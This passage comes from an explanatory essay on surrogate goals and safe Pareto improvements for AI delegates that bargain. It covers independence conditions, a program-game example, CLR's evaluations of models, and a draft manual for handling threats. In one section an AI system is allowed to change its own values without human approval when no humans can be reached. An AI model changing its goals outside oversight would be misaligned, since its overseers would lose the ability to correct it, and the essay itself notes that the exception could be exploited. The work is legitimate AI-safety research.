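and in the token game when

5q − 2(1 − q) > 4q + 3(1 − q).

Both conditions reduce to q > 5/6. A crash is now much less harmful, but neither driver has any more reason to dare. Both drivers can also prefer the token game even if they disagree about who would have swerved in the original game.

In this example, the extra value comes from one driver's additional option to concede, which gives the other driver 8 and herself nothing. She would never normally choose this, because swerving is always better for her. In the token game, the drivers first commit to act on the result, then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. If he writes "dare" and she writes "swerve", she concedes and he gives her 3 of his 8, which leaves him with 5 and her with 3.

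The 60-or-40 game has no such spare value. A split of 60 and 40 already uses up the whole resource, so improving it for one side makes it worse for the other, and improving only the clash would change the incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party could help by buying a contract whose value depends on the outcome of the token game, much as an insurer takes on a risk. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In experiments on randomly generated games, their methods produced larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods, especially when players could pay each other.

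### What each side would want to check

Hugh should join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't lead Marta to demand more. DiGiovanni describes two tests Hugh could apply to Marta's demand.

Participation independence means Marta demands what she would have demanded if Hugh hadn't joined. If she does, he can't improve his bargaining position by staying out.

Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires her to demand what she would have demanded if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't join. Suppose she expects him to agree to a simulated war, so she demands 60 and sticks to that whether or not he agrees. This satisfies participation independence. But if she had known that he would refuse, she would have demanded 40, so she violates foreknowledge independence.

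The difference matters if Hugh demands 60 and then declines to join. They fight a real war and each ends up with 20. Without Marta's false expectation, he would have got 60 and she 40. A side that satisfies foreknowledge independence avoids this danger, because its plans for a harmless conflict don't make it more aggressive towards opponents who want a real one.

DiGiovanni is unsure whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, it matters when the delegate gets its surrogate goal. A delegate that already has one will set its demands carefully, because it cares about the money that others might burn in response. If Hugh sets the demands himself and adds the surrogate goal later, he can be reckless, because the harm would fall on the delegate. He might also spend years making other decisions, such as how to train the delegate, on the assumption that it will protect him.

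Critics doubt that such independence would last. Suppose many companies use surrogate goals, and each year they copy the delegates that lost the least. As long as rivals threaten only to burn money, the delegates that refuse most often will lose the least, so each generation will refuse more often. Eventually threats to burn money will stop being profitable, and if the delegates still give in to threats against cranes, rivals will go back to threatening cranes. Critics also argue that judging a surrogate goal from a single threat requires asking whether the parties will meet again and what each knew about the other's plans. They expect such schemes to achieve little more than ordinary contracts between parties who are reasonably open with each other.

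This is a serious objection to any delegate that its owner can adjust after every dispute. It is less persuasive when both sides fix their delegates before a single dispute so damaging that nobody could learn from it. The Center on Long-Term Risk is most concerned with this second kind of conflict.

### Two people, three meeting times

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two principals whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

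If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, no meeting takes place. They could prevent this by agreeing beforehand on a fallback in case they clash. But if one wants the fallback to be slot 1 and the other wants slot 2, they have the same disagreement about the fallback.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study assistants that can read each other's code and renegotiate after a clash. Each assistant announces a set of outcomes it would accept, rather than a single fallback, and they choose an outcome that is in both sets. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. That minimum is the lowest payoff a side could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. Here slots 1 and 2 are efficient, so the minimum is 1 for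 each principal. Slot 3 gives both principals that payoff, and neither ends up worse off than if they had given in.

The guarantee covers only this minimum, so the parties can still fail to reach anything better. It also requires each side to be confident that the other won't punish its willingness to renegotiate, or respond to this kind of fallback by withdrawing offers it would otherwise have made. The proof also assumes that the sides choose their programs independently, which may not hold if one can announce its commitment first and try to influence the other.

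The meeting example shows why the beliefs matter. If slot 3 is always available as a fallback, an assistant that insists on its favourite slot gets a payoff of 3 when the other gives way and 1 when they clash. An assistant that gives way gets only 1, so both have an incentive to insist. DiGiovanni accepts that the published method has a related weakness, because it offers the fallback even to a side that renegotiates more aggressively, and thinks that making the offer conditional should fix this. Another worry is that a side may check only whether the other uses safe Pareto improvements, without looking closely at its code, and bargain harder if it does.

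### How people could shut the option out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AI systems will rule them out by mistake. A sensible-sounding safety rule could do this, such as one that forbids an AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI bound by the rule could not adopt a surrogate goal, and its opponents would have to threaten whatever it already cared about.

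DiGiovanni suggests an exception for a surrogate goal when the system can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. That may be too optimistic, because the system itself would have to decide whether a new goal was harmless and whether all humans were out of reach, and a system with bad intentions could exploit either judgement. Developers could avoid most of this danger by approving a specific surrogate goal before deployment.

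People could also remove a surrogate goal accidentally. If Hugh trains his delegate by scoring its decisions, he may give it a low score for giving up a contract so that Marta won't burn her own money. Enough low scores like that would train the surrogate goal out of the delegate. Similarly, a hasty public commitment to fight any real war over the harbour would rule out a simulated war.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has started testing whether current models make such mistakes. The planned tests check whether a model recommends commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, suggests such an improvement when it would clearly help, and can recognise one from a definition. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run the tests and what should count as a clear failure. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announces a brief report on the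 first tests of models' commitments but gives no results. In the research agenda, DiGiovanni reports from experience that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with plenty of background material. This is only an anecdote, but it is a reason not to let a model design its own surrogate goal yet.

### A page for the overseers' manual

A page on threats, of the kind that Clifton's agenda proposed, might include these instructions:

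1. Ask whether the other side would still carry out its warning if it knew in advance that you would refuse. If so, treat the warning as information, as you would a bank's warning about missed payments.
2. If someone threatens to burn money, have one copy rewrite the message as the matching real threat. Ask another copy how to answer the rewritten message, and follow that answer.
3. If money is burning but nobody is making a demand, act as you would have without the surrogate goal.
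4. Refuse demands backed by threats to do something that neither the user nor the surrogate goal gives you a reason to prevent.
5. Before you make a demand, write down what you would ask for if you knew that the other side would reject every arrangement for making conflict harmless. Ask for that.
6. Don't bind the user to a demand if doing so would prevent you from later replacing a real conflict with a harmless one.

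The second instruction follows the three-step method, and the third and fourth address the side effects that Oesterheld and colleagues tested for. The fifth is meant to ensure foreknowledge independence, and the last is meant to keep a safe Pareto improvement possible.

The simple prompt, which explained surrogate goals and asked the model to behave accordingly, was the least successful method in the experiments. A manual is also a kind of prompt, and one that asked the same of Hugh might fail in the same way. The manual should therefore tell him exactly how to split up the question instead of relying on him to take burned money seriously.

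Even then, the second instruction may not work as well for copies of Hugh as it did for language models. The call that answered the translated threat hadn't seen a description of surrogate goals, but every copy of Hugh has read the manual. A copy who receives a question about wrecked cranes will suspect that it started as a threat to burn money, and he may refuse because he thinks refusing would do no harm. The researchers could leave the explanation out of the last step, and the designers of an HCH-like scheme could similarly give this page only to the copies who detect and rewrite threats. But then those copies would no longer be identical to the ones who answer.
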